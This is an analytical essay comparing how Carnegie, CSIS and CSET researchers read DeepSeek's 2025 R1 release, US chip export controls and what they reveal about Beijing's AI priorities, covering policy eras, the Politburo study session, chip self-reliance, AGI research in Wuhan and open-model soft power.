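# US think tanks on DeepSeek and Beijing's AI priorities: Carnegie, CSIS and CSET

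## DeepSeek's 2025 release, US chip controls and the analysts compared

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company that became known around the world in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best models American companies then offered. In Washington, the release started an argument about US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. It also raised the question of whether DeepSeek's success had changed what China's leaders want from AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all published on the subject during 2025. They used different evidence and mostly did not respond to one another, so most of the contrasts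 between them come from comparing their publications.

### DeepSeek and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as a subsidiary of High-Flyer Capital Management, an algorithmic-trading hedge fund he had cofounded in 2015. The fund supplied money, engineers and a large stock of chips. Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a press report that High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022. The A100 was then the world's most advanced AI chip, and only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many. Liang describes the lab's mission as research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

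In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model that RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rates as roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4. R1, released on January 20, 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had pioneered this approach the year before. In the interview *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie judged R1 roughly on par with OpenAI's o1 of September 2024. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen put DeepSeek's January models level with the best American models of summer 2024. Both estimates place DeepSeek months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

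Sheehan said people were startled by how DeepSeek got there. It had an early version of R1 only a couple of months after OpenAI's release, whereas Chinese companies had previously taken far longer to catch up. It also used much less compute, the computing power needed to build a model (training) and run it for users (inference). DeepSeek's famous figure of under $6 million for training leaves out most of what the company spent. DeepSeek also gave R1 away as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, adapt and run its trained parameters. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security studies institute, points out that R1 is not fully open-source because DeepSeek withheld its complete training data and code.

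By January 27 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day. Investors reasoned that if a leading model needs less compute, AI companies will buy fewer chips. Sheehan and Sam Winter-Levy, also of Carnegie, both pointed out that cheaper models might instead increase chip purchases by raising total demand for AI. By early March Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered. President Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American companies, and people in the technology industry spoke of a "Sputnik moment", according to Just Security's *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek*.

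Allen thought the excitement was partly overdone, because AI developers had been getting more performance per dollar every year and DeepSeek's gains fit that trend. The surprise was that they came from a Chinese lab whose technical staff had apparently trained almost entirely in China. Allen also told Congress that some of the press coverage came about because users of free AI models could watch a model reason for the first time, and liked it. If Allen is right, January 2025 changed people's estimate of Chinese labs more than it changed the technology. That matters for the question about the Chinese state because leaders also base policy on such estimates.

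China's leaders noticed DeepSeek. On February 17, Xi Jinping met a group of technology executives that included Liang. On April 25, the Politburo, the top leadership body of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* explains that an outside academic or official leads a discussion of one topic at such sessions, and that the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important. Xi then states priorities, and the state news agency publishes a summary. The introduction to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), says this was the first session on AI since 2018.

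### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

US policy tightened, loosened and tightened again over these years.

| Date | US measure | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Limits on the processing power and connection speed of chips sold to China | China loses access to Nvidia's A100 and H100; Nvidia sells it the A800 and H800, adapted to stay within the limits |
| October 2023 | Revised limits | The A800 and H800 fall under the ban; Nvidia turns to the H20, a weaker chip suited to inference |
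| December 2024 | Countrywide restriction on advanced high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips | Chinese chip designers lose their legal foreign supply, after months in which they could stockpile |
| January 2025 | The "Foundry Rule", a white list for advanced chip production | Chinese designers can no longer easily order AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Legal H20 sales to China stop |
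| July 2025 | The administration says it will grant H20 licenses | The legal route reopens |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers | China regains a legal route to a more capable chip; Nvidia's best chips stay off limits |
| November 2026 | Licenses for chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Chinese companies face limits on renting American chips abroad |

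Allen's report describes the measures up to January 2025. The newest measure addresses a gap in all the earlier ones, which governed chip shipments but left Chinese companies free to rent computing power from data centers in third countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, released the rule on November 15 and said its purpose was to close that route (BIS, 2026). According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the rule requires data centers abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users, and it requires additional licenses for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. That article says the rule took effect immediately, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed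 Case* (2026), citing the bureau, gives the effective date as November 19.

These rules changed while the analysts were writing. Allen's report came out a month before the H20 restriction. Carnegie's main paper appeared the same week in July 2025 that the administration reversed the restriction, and still lists tighter H20 limits among the pressures on Chinese labs. Papers published that spring or summer could not account for the H200 decision or the 2026 remote-access rule.

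### The works compared

Carnegie's first contribution was the interview with Sheehan and Winter-Levy on January 28, 2025, eight days after R1's release. They gave quick expert judgments, mostly about markets and chips. One of Sheehan's answers was directly about Chinese policy. He said that DeepSeek had boosted the government's confidence, and that a confident government might in time control the industry more tightly. In July, Scott Singer and Sheehan developed that idea into a research paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They use policy history as evidence, tracing regulations, the relative standing of ministries, economic figures and official statements from 2017 onward, and divide the period into four eras.

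Allen directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS and earlier worked on AI strategy at the US Defense Department. The CSIS report of March 7, 2025 consists of 21 "key judgments" and is mainly about chips, although its title mentions DeepSeek. Allen asks how DeepSeek got its Nvidia hardware and, at greater length, whether China can make its own AI chips. The answer to the second question depends on Huawei, on its manufacturer SMIC, and on SMIC's yield, the share of manufactured chips that work fully. Huawei's AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the 910C, which combines two 910B dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits). Public records leave most of this uncertain. Allen uses company filings, press reports and DeepSeek's technical papers, but many of the most striking figures come from unnamed people in government and industry. These figures are often more specific than anything in print,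 and outsiders cannot check them. Allen's later testimony to the House subcommittee is largely a shorter version of the report.

No single document represents CSET's view, but two pieces discuss what R1 implies for export controls. In a *Newsweek* op-ed, Jack Corrigan and Sam Bresnick argued that DeepSeek had found an efficient way to build strong models, which undercuts the assumption that denying China chips would greatly slow it. According to CSET's summary, they also thought China was closer to the United States than people had believed. In a passage CSET quotes from their piece for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller wrote that the shortage of compute had probably prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations. Neither claim is about what Chinese leaders want.

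Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, came closer to that subject in a short comment for DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions published the week after the April study session. Toner compared the wording of the official summary with earlier party statements on AI and found it notable how little had changed. Singer, writing in the same forum, stressed what was new in Xi's language about risk. The two comments are the closest Carnegie and CSET come to a direct exchange, though neither author replies to the other.

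William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou focused on state-funded laboratories rather than the leaders. Their May 2025 CSET report, *Wuhan's AI Development*, draws on Chinese-language sources such as institute websites, city notices and a state funding guide. It documents projects in Wuhan that take a different approach to AGI from DeepSeek's, using AI systems that learn from real surroundings or close simulations of them. The report describes AGI as a goal of China's national government, whereas Toner observed that the Politburo summary never mentions it. A December follow-up by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *China's Embodied AI* (2025), extends the argument to robots and drones.

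Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen's *Foreign Affairs* article of July 25, *China's Overlooked AI Strategy* (2025), treats R1 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a challenge to American dominance. According to the Atlantic Council's notice, *Daniels publishes article on China's soft power strategy in AI* (2025), they argue that cheap open models give China soft power, particularly in the developing world. Their RAND publication, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026), recommends stronger American support for open models and recalibrating export controls.

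### Three questions inside one

"Did Beijing's priorities shift?" runs together at least three questions, and an analyst can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction.

One question is whether China's leaders spend more of their time and authority on AI than they did before R1. The February meeting and the April study session suggest that they do, but they already gave AI a lot of attention. The government published a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed at world leadership by 2030, and the Politburo held its earlier AI session in 2018. The leaders could also hold more meetings without changing their aims.

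Another question is which kind of AI China's leaders favor. They could put the state's money and compute behind frontier models, with AGI as the eventual goal, or they could concentrate on adoption, as in AI+, the government's campaign to spread AI through industry and public services. Sheehan made a similar distinction in January between a race to build the most powerful model and a race to build useful, affordable ones, and said that Chinese companies tend to focus on the latter. Liang, who runs DeepSeek, is nonetheless committed to AGI. Both points concern companies' aims, which may differ from the state's, so neither settles what the Politburo wants.

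The remaining question is whether leaders push harder for self-reliance or for political control. Self-reliance means making key technologies, above all chips, without foreign suppliers. Political control means deciding what AI companies may do at home, what their models may tell users and whom their researchers may meet. A drive for self-reliance is weak evidence of whether leaders favor frontier models or adoption, because a country needs chips both to train advanced models and to run ordinary ones in thousands of hospitals and offices.

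Carnegie's analysts discuss all three questions but focus mostly on adoption and political control. Allen at CSIS discusses self-reliance in terms of chips and mentions leaders' attention only briefly. At CSET, Toner examines attention and continuity in the leaders' own words, Hannas and colleagues examine the pursuit of AGI in state-funded research, and the other analysts write mainly about export controls and China's influence abroad.

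## Evidence from policy history: Carnegie on confidence, growth and control

In the January 2025 interview with Sheehan and Winter-Levy, Sheehan expected DeepSeek's success to bring the company far more resources at first, and thought heavier government control of the industry might follow. He based this prediction on the period before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when, according to Sheehan, the Chinese government believed it had roughly caught up with the United States in AI, or even moved ahead. That belief contributed to the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, because officials saw little risk of falling behind. ChatGPT shook their confidence, and they eased up on generative AI. DeepSeek emerged in this more lenient period, which its success could help to end.

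### Two variables and four eras

The July paper for the Carnegie Endowment starts from two aims of China's leaders that can conflict: economic growth from AI, and control over AI companies and the information their products give people. The leaders' confidence in Chinese AI and the state of the economy determine which aim takes priority. When the leaders think China is behind, they promote the technology and regulate it lightly, and when they think it is strong, they tighten control. A booming economy can absorb the damage that a crackdown does to companies, but in a weak economy that damage is harder to bear. Singer and Sheehan apply both factors to each of their four eras.

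| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economic indicators | Signature policies | Leading agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Low: leaders see China as catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year; China's share of global investment in AI startups jumps from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 | The 2017 national AI plan; little regulation | Ministry of Science and Technology |
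| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | High: Chinese companies dominate facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms (March 2022) and on deepfakes (January 2023) | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Interim rules on generative AI (July 2023) | Cyberspace Administration and National Development and Reform Commission |
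| Crossroads, from early 2025 | High after R1 | Venture funding for Chinese AI startups down almost 50% in the first quarter of 2025 | Rules on labeling AI-generated content (March 2025) | "TBD" |

The best evidence comes from the Catch-Up Era, because the draft and final versions of one regulation can be compared. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan call that standard effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars objected in roundtables and articles, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, published three months later, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic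 planner, signed it second, ahead of five other agencies, and signing order is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Beijing also put off a comprehensive national AI law.

Singer and Sheehan argue that confidence and the economy moved together in the earlier eras, which made the choice between growth and control fairly obvious. In 2025 they diverged for the first time. R1 restored the leaders' confidence while the wider economy remained weak and private investors pulled back. High confidence should push Beijing toward control, but a weak economy should push it toward leniency. The model does not predict which pressure will prevail, hence the name "Crossroads".

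### The evidence for a change after R1

Singer and Sheehan found that Beijing was both supporting and supervising DeepSeek. Top leaders invited AI founders to meetings and encouraged local governments to use AI. State-owned companies and local authorities rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, despite carrying billions of dollars of debt. Doctors used the models to help with treatment plans, and officials used them in searches for missing people. Liaoning, an industrial province in the northeast, set out to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The rush was partly political, since provincial officials wanted to attract investment and look competent. The same actors had behaved this way after the 2017 plan.

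Most of the signs of tighter control concerned DeepSeek. Authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Leading AI researchers were also told to avoid travel to the United States. The labeling rules applied to the whole industry and, from September 2025, required both visible marks on AI-generated content and hidden tags in the files.

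Even so, adoption remained the main goal. Singer and Sheehan describe a return to "a core focus on domestic economic diffusion" into what Beijing calls the real economy. They trace AI+ to a leadership conference on the economy in December 2024, the month before R1 came out, so DeepSeek cannot have started the adoption drive. It did make the drive cheaper, because many provinces could build local applications on a free frontier model, when none could sensibly have trained its own.

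### How well the history supports the model

The paper covers only four eras, and its figures fit the model less neatly than its text suggests. In the Go-Go Era, growth was a healthy 6.5 percent and investment in AI was surging, yet Beijing hardly regulated, which only low confidence explains. The Crackdown Era began in 2020, the weakest year for growth in the table. That November, before growth rebounded to 8.4 percent, authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial company linked to Alibaba. Confidence and growth thus seem to have diverged twice before 2025, and policy seems to have followed confidence both times. If so, the paper's prediction of tighter control after R1 should have been firmer. But two cases are limited evidence, and officials in 2020 may have expected the pandemic slump to pass quickly.

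A bigger problem is that the paper has very little evidence of what the leaders believed, though it has independent measures of Chinese capability, such as market shares in facial recognition and counts of research publications. For the Crackdown Era, Singer and Sheehan infer from the move toward strict regulation that leaders believed control would do no harm, but this belief is supposed to explain the regulation. For 2025 they hedge, writing that the party had "seemingly" learned from DeepSeek's achievement that the gap had largely closed. Statements leaders made before a policy change would be a better test.

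The crackdown also has other explanations. Beijing's view of its AI companies can hardly explain why it destroyed much of the for-profit tutoring industry. A June 2026 article in War on the Rocks treats the Ant case as a matter of power. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized China's regulators, and a month later Beijing cancelled Ant's listing. On this reading, the state improvises in response to companies that defy it, with no cycle behind its decisions. Both accounts fit the events of 2020, but only Sheehan's argument predicts more control when AI companies are strong and obedient, as DeepSeek appeared to be in 2025.

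Some of the evidence from 2025 is also thin. The claims about investors, headhunters and passports all come from a single March 2025 article in *The Information*, a technology news site. The labeling rules changed little, since the deepfake rules of January 2023 had already required labels on AI-generated content. The fall in venture funding covers one quarter, and R1 appeared almost three weeks into it. American limits on investment in China had also been making it harder for Chinese AI companies to raise money, so the fall is only limited evidence about the Chinese economy.

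Singer and Sheehan left open the main question of how far Beijing will tighten control, and did not name a leading agency for the new era. They expected a stronger economy to bring more control, but thought geopolitical tension or domestic unrest could also shift the balance. They thought a shortage of advanced chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model and could hold back adoption.

### From slogan to policy: AI+ after August 2025

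In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called AI+ a "policy meme", a rallying cry that showed officials what the leadership wanted without giving ministries specific tasks. That description soon went out of date, because on August 26 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a policy document on carrying out AI+. It covers six fields, including science, industry and government, and assigns the NDRC to coordinate the work. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, which supports the paper's judgment that adoption is the core aim.

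Support for developers also continued. Lawfare described the city of Beijing's 2026 compute voucher program, along with local subsidies meant to attract AI companies. *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) says Chinese developers pursue goals other than reaching the frontier partly because of Beijing's policy focus and partly because of constraints on the industry.

### Tighter control in 2026

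Later events have supported the forecast of heavier control. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. In June the authorities tightened controls on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, the Ministry of Commerce then called in Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open-weight ones. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI startups, which would extend to the industry the kind of screening that DeepSeek's investors had reportedly faced.

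Travel limits have also spread. Some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad since earlier in 2026, and by September some executives' spouses and children needed it as well, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Huang Hsin-hui's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but regulations that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people who endanger industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). This makes the 2025 story about DeepSeek's passports easier to believe.

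The most detailed measure came on October 16, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until November 15, but exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the notice, including those already under way. The state-run Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

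The broad exemptions protect most of what Chinese AI companies sell abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreign customers could keep using even restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. A company that installed a restricted model abroad would come under the rules. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) reported the ministry's assurance that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that licenses for open-source releases would be close to automatic.

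The draft is therefore milder than the July talks suggested it might be. It is also somewhat at odds with *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, published two weeks earlier by the American Enterprise Institute, in which Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) forecasts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Fedasiuk could still be right, because a company that needs a license, even an automatic one, depends on officials continuing to grant it.

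Sheehan predicted the direction correctly, but the reason may be different. The Crackdown Era was largely about online content and the power of big platforms, and the Cyberspace Administration led on AI rules. In 2026 the commerce ministry and the NDRC took the most prominent steps, and they were concerned about technology, companies and people leaving China. Two of the Reuters sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can exploit software vulnerabilities, and about Washington using it against China. That worry is closer to fear than to confidence. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, contrasted Beijing's growing confidence in its open-source labs with its concern about what their models could do (FDD 2026). Singer and Sheehan noticed in 2025 that Beijing was coming to treat AI as a national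 security matter, but their two variables do not account for a government that tightens control because it feels threatened.

Economic concerns did not stop Beijing from introducing the new measures. Growth was 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), below the 5.4 percent that the Carnegie paper gives for 2023. Singer and Sheehan had expected more control if the economy improved, but control increased without an obvious improvement. Economic concerns may still have shaped the exemptions, which let companies keep earning money from foreign users.

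Sheehan's later writing also makes the trade-off between control and growth look less sharp. The subtitle of *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a June 2026 commentary (Sheehan 2026), reads "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." If regulation and success can go together, leaders have less reason to wait for a strong economy before tightening the rules. Tighter rules also need not mean slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that officials pushed back when calls to slow AI down reached China in the fall of 2026, while Chinese technology and policy circles were skeptical but did not reject the idea outright.

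## Evidence from leaders' words and state-funded research: continuity or change

Singer and Sheehan had to infer the beliefs of China's leaders from the country's policies. The leaders' own statements are more direct evidence, although officials prepare them carefully for publication. Analysts at all three think tanks drew on such statements in 2025, and a team at CSET examined the research the Chinese state funds.

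### The April 2025 study session

Outsiders know the Politburo's AI session of April 25, 2025 only through a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, which CSET translated. The summary's headline puts self-reliance first, then applications, then "orderly development". Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and called for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, so that China would control the whole system on which its AI runs. He counted China's data, industrial base and huge market as advantages. He also listed tools for officials, including tax policy, government procurement and AI education at every level of schooling. The summary also warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. It ends with an offer to help developing countries build their own capabilities.

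The summary does not mention large language models, AGI, DeepSeek or any other company. Xinhua reported that the Politburo heard a lecture and discussed it, but quoted only Xi.

An anonymous article in the newsletter ChinaTalk describes how the party prepares these sessions. Officials choose an expert, adjust the lecture to the leader's priorities, and hold up to three dress rehearsals. A professor who spoke in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months. If officials began planning the AI session in January 2025, when R1 came out, they would have been ready in late April. DeepSeek may therefore explain the timing, but it explains less about the content, because a session usually publicizes views the leader already holds.

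Such a summary is good evidence of what Xi wants officials to do, since they treat it as guidance. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 policy on blockchain quoted Xi's remarks at a 2019 session. A summary is much weaker evidence of what the leaders privately believe or what they fund in secret. Nine generals were removed five months after a July 2023 session on the "governance of military affairs", and nobody could have predicted this from the published text.

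### Continuity, with a louder warning about risk

In the DigiChina forum, Toner noted that there was no mention of large language models, AGI, generative AI, reasoning models or agents, all of which had become important since the previous AI session in 2018. The choice of speaker, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, seemed to confirm that the leaders had little special interest in them. Toner described Zheng as an "old-school" researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, outside the areas that were booming. But Toner also pointed out that China had been writing rules for generative AI, so the leaders clearly knew about it and may only have preferred not to emphasize it to an outside audience.

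Singer saw a strategy of faster adoption at home combined with self-sufficiency at every level of the technology. He singled out Xi's language on risk, the most direct Xi had used, and the specific measures that came with it. He took these as a sign of imminent regulation.

The two comments are easier to judge against the 2018 summary, which several of the forum's contributors and ChinaTalk used for comparison.

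| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Applications | Research should follow needs and problems; a point in the body of the text | "Strongly oriented toward applications"; in the headline |
| Risk | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | The same aim, plus "unprecedented risks" and an emergency-response system |
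| Other countries | No comparable passage | A full paragraph on common rules and help for developing countries |

Toner is right that the main aims are old but does not discuss the risk passage. Singer, who is right that the warning in that passage is new, also presents adoption and self-sufficiency as reinforcing existing strategy, so the two hardly disagree. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, come closest to combining the two views. They note that Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks "unprecedented" and that such documents usually give safety a sentence or two. They still conclude that Xi gave China's position on safety more emphasis without changing its direction, and they doubt that the speech will speed up the work of agencies that already have detailed plans.

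Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, says DeepSeek's success "has not led to a strategic adjustment." In Loke's account, the state supplies organization and resources and leaves breakthroughs to the market. Beijing took the same approach after ChatGPT, widening access to data and compute across the country rather than picking a few companies to pursue AGI.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads the passage on chips as much more urgent. He thinks it responds to what the leaders probably see as an existential threat: falling behind in AI while Washington restricts chips and tries to decide where others may develop advanced systems. Xi's published words do not mention the United States, so Triolo is inferring this from the circumstances. His reading also fits poorly with Carnegie's argument that R1 had restored the leaders' confidence. Loke and Triolo could both be right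 if American pressure made Beijing pursue an unchanged strategy harder, in which case DeepSeek would have had little to do with the added effort.

### The February meeting and the old aim of self-reliance

Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS recounts what Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi at a meeting with technology executives on February 17. Ren said recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chip production. He also said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the entire chip supply chain by 2028. Allen thinks policymakers should take the prediction seriously, and cites it as a sign of renewed optimism in China.

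Ren had good reason to sound optimistic in front of Xi, because Huawei benefits from state support for Chinese chips. The 70 percent figure is also an industry leader's promise, not a Politburo target. The seating at the meeting does suggest how the leaders rank industries. The most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD, according to a second ChinaTalk article, a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether China is racing toward AGI. Liang also met Premier Li Qiang, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The finished report promoted AI+ and the wide use of large models, which was hardly a special concession to a founder who wants to build AGI.

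The CSIS report calls technological self-sufficiency a "longstanding objective" of China's. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony given to a Senate subcommittee in December, Allen (2025) refers to the chip self-sufficiency goals in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015. The aim therefore predates both the October 2022 controls and Washington's decision in April 2018 to cut the telecommunications company ZTE off from American components.

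Allen told the senators that the ZTE case made "a massive impression" on Chinese leaders, who treated it as a turning point and used it to justify pursuing self-reliance more aggressively. Beijing then told local governments to do everything in their power to promote the chip industry. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, a project that occupied more than 800 people full time, although no significant US controls yet applied to the company. The party also ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own chip industry, but he denies that this shows they sped up the industry's progress, which depends on more than desire.

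Allen also argues that no American policy could now persuade Beijing to give up its goal of self-reliance. If the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own, because it would never trust the supply to last. The comparison is weaker for companies than for the state, since an internet company that needs chips to serve its customers this year has commercial reasons to buy the best available. For the Politburo's priorities, the timing matters most. Beijing's push for self-reliance had intensified about seven years before R1, so DeepSeek cannot have started it.

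Another CSIS researcher, Yasir Atalan, gave the state a much larger role in R1. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Atalan noted that three other Chinese labs announced competitive models around the same time, just before the Lunar New Year, and called the releases "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government." Atalan offers no evidence beyond the timing, and companies have their own reasons to publish before a long holiday. Allen instead traces DeepSeek's success to the resources and experience of its parent company, High-Flyer. If Atalan were right, Beijing would already have been directing the leading labs before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so the release would have resulted from Beijing's priorities and could not have changed them.

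### AGI research in Wuhan

Toner found no mention of AGI in the leaders' published words, but Hannas and colleagues found it in state-funded institutes' descriptions of their own work. Their report on Wuhan covers two groups that set up in the same development zone. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a platform for general AI, initially meant to bring AI into the city's industry and research. In November 2022 Peking University led the creation of a second institute. Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former UCLA professor who also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

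Zhu's group favors "embodiment", in which a system learns by acting in real or simulated surroundings, and rejects the idea that a system can reach general intelligence by learning from a fixed store of text. The developers also build in values meant to guide what the system explores and does, and the CSET team says these values serve the party's priorities. In Wuhan, the system learns in a "large-scale social simulator", a three-dimensional virtual society that one of its developers says contains millions of simulated people. Officials could use the simulator to test policies or monitor crowd movements while the AI learns from the data. The CSET team expects Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it appears to work.

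There is good evidence that these projects exist, and they are more than minor academic exercises. The city's AI computing center quadrupled its capacity between 2021 and September 2024. But most descriptions of the technology come from the people building it, who have an interest in making it sound important. The Academy of Sciences' part of the project relies on a large multimodal model, so it supplements the mainstream approach more than it replaces it.

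The report gives less evidence for its claim that the national government shares DeepSeek's goal of AGI. It cites DeepSeek's description of itself and earlier work by the same authors. It also says that the 2025 guide of China's main science-funding agency confirmed state backing for the simulator, but the passage it quotes describes research on simulations in general and does not name the Wuhan project. An earlier CSET study by the same authors traced the AGI aim to the 2017 national plan. It examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most concerned routine applications, while a significant minority concerned technologies that could lead to AGI.

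The evidence from Hannas and colleagues therefore also points to continuity, though of a different kind from Toner's. The Wuhan projects began before ChatGPT, so the state was paying for AGI research long before R1. The report cannot show how much this research matters to the Politburo compared with adoption, because it gives no budget for either. The report's December follow-up makes that comparison harder. It finds that China supports embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI, so money for robots could serve either purpose.

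### Open models and influence abroad

Daniels and Dohmen address a priority that many debates about AGI leave out. In *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work*, a collection of short comments by Daniels, Repnikova and colleagues (2025), Daniels explains how open-weight models could bring China influence. R1 and Kimi K2 perform well and present fewer obstacles than closed American products. China also presents itself as a champion of developing countries in international talks on AI, and people in those countries tend to be more optimistic about the technology. If those countries build their services on Chinese models, Chinese technology becomes part of their basic infrastructure. In March 2026, Daniels and Dohmen pointed out that the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans both call for open models.

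The April 2025 summary supports part of this. Toner also noticed the prominence of developing countries and expected the theme to last as the United States withdrew from international leadership. It was still present in July 2026, when Xi announced measures to help developing countries build AI capacity, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). American policy has also helped China's outreach. In Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that Washington's temporary block on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 pushed other governments toward models that nobody can take away from them.

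It is less clear that Beijing planned the open-source strategy. Xi did not mention open-source models at the study session, and DeepSeek had already released R1 by then. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in DigiChina's March 2026 forum, sees the strategy as a commercial bet. In this view, a company short of compute can sensibly give its models away and compete on efficiency, which "happens to serve state goals." The government's 2026 work report promised support for open-source AI communities. R1 may have changed policy here by showing Beijing the diplomatic value of what a private company had done for its own reasons.

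### Does Beijing want AGI?

The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, challenges Toner and Loke most directly in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. The paper begins with the 2017 national plan, which listed general AI models among its research subjects, and Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones". Local governments then pursued AGI by name. Beijing's city government backed Zhu's institute from 2020 and published measures in 2023 to explore new routes to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and Shanghai launched a program in the same month as the Politburo session. In this account, national policy followed in 2025, when the industry ministry and the AI+ plan promoted general models and agents throughout the economy.

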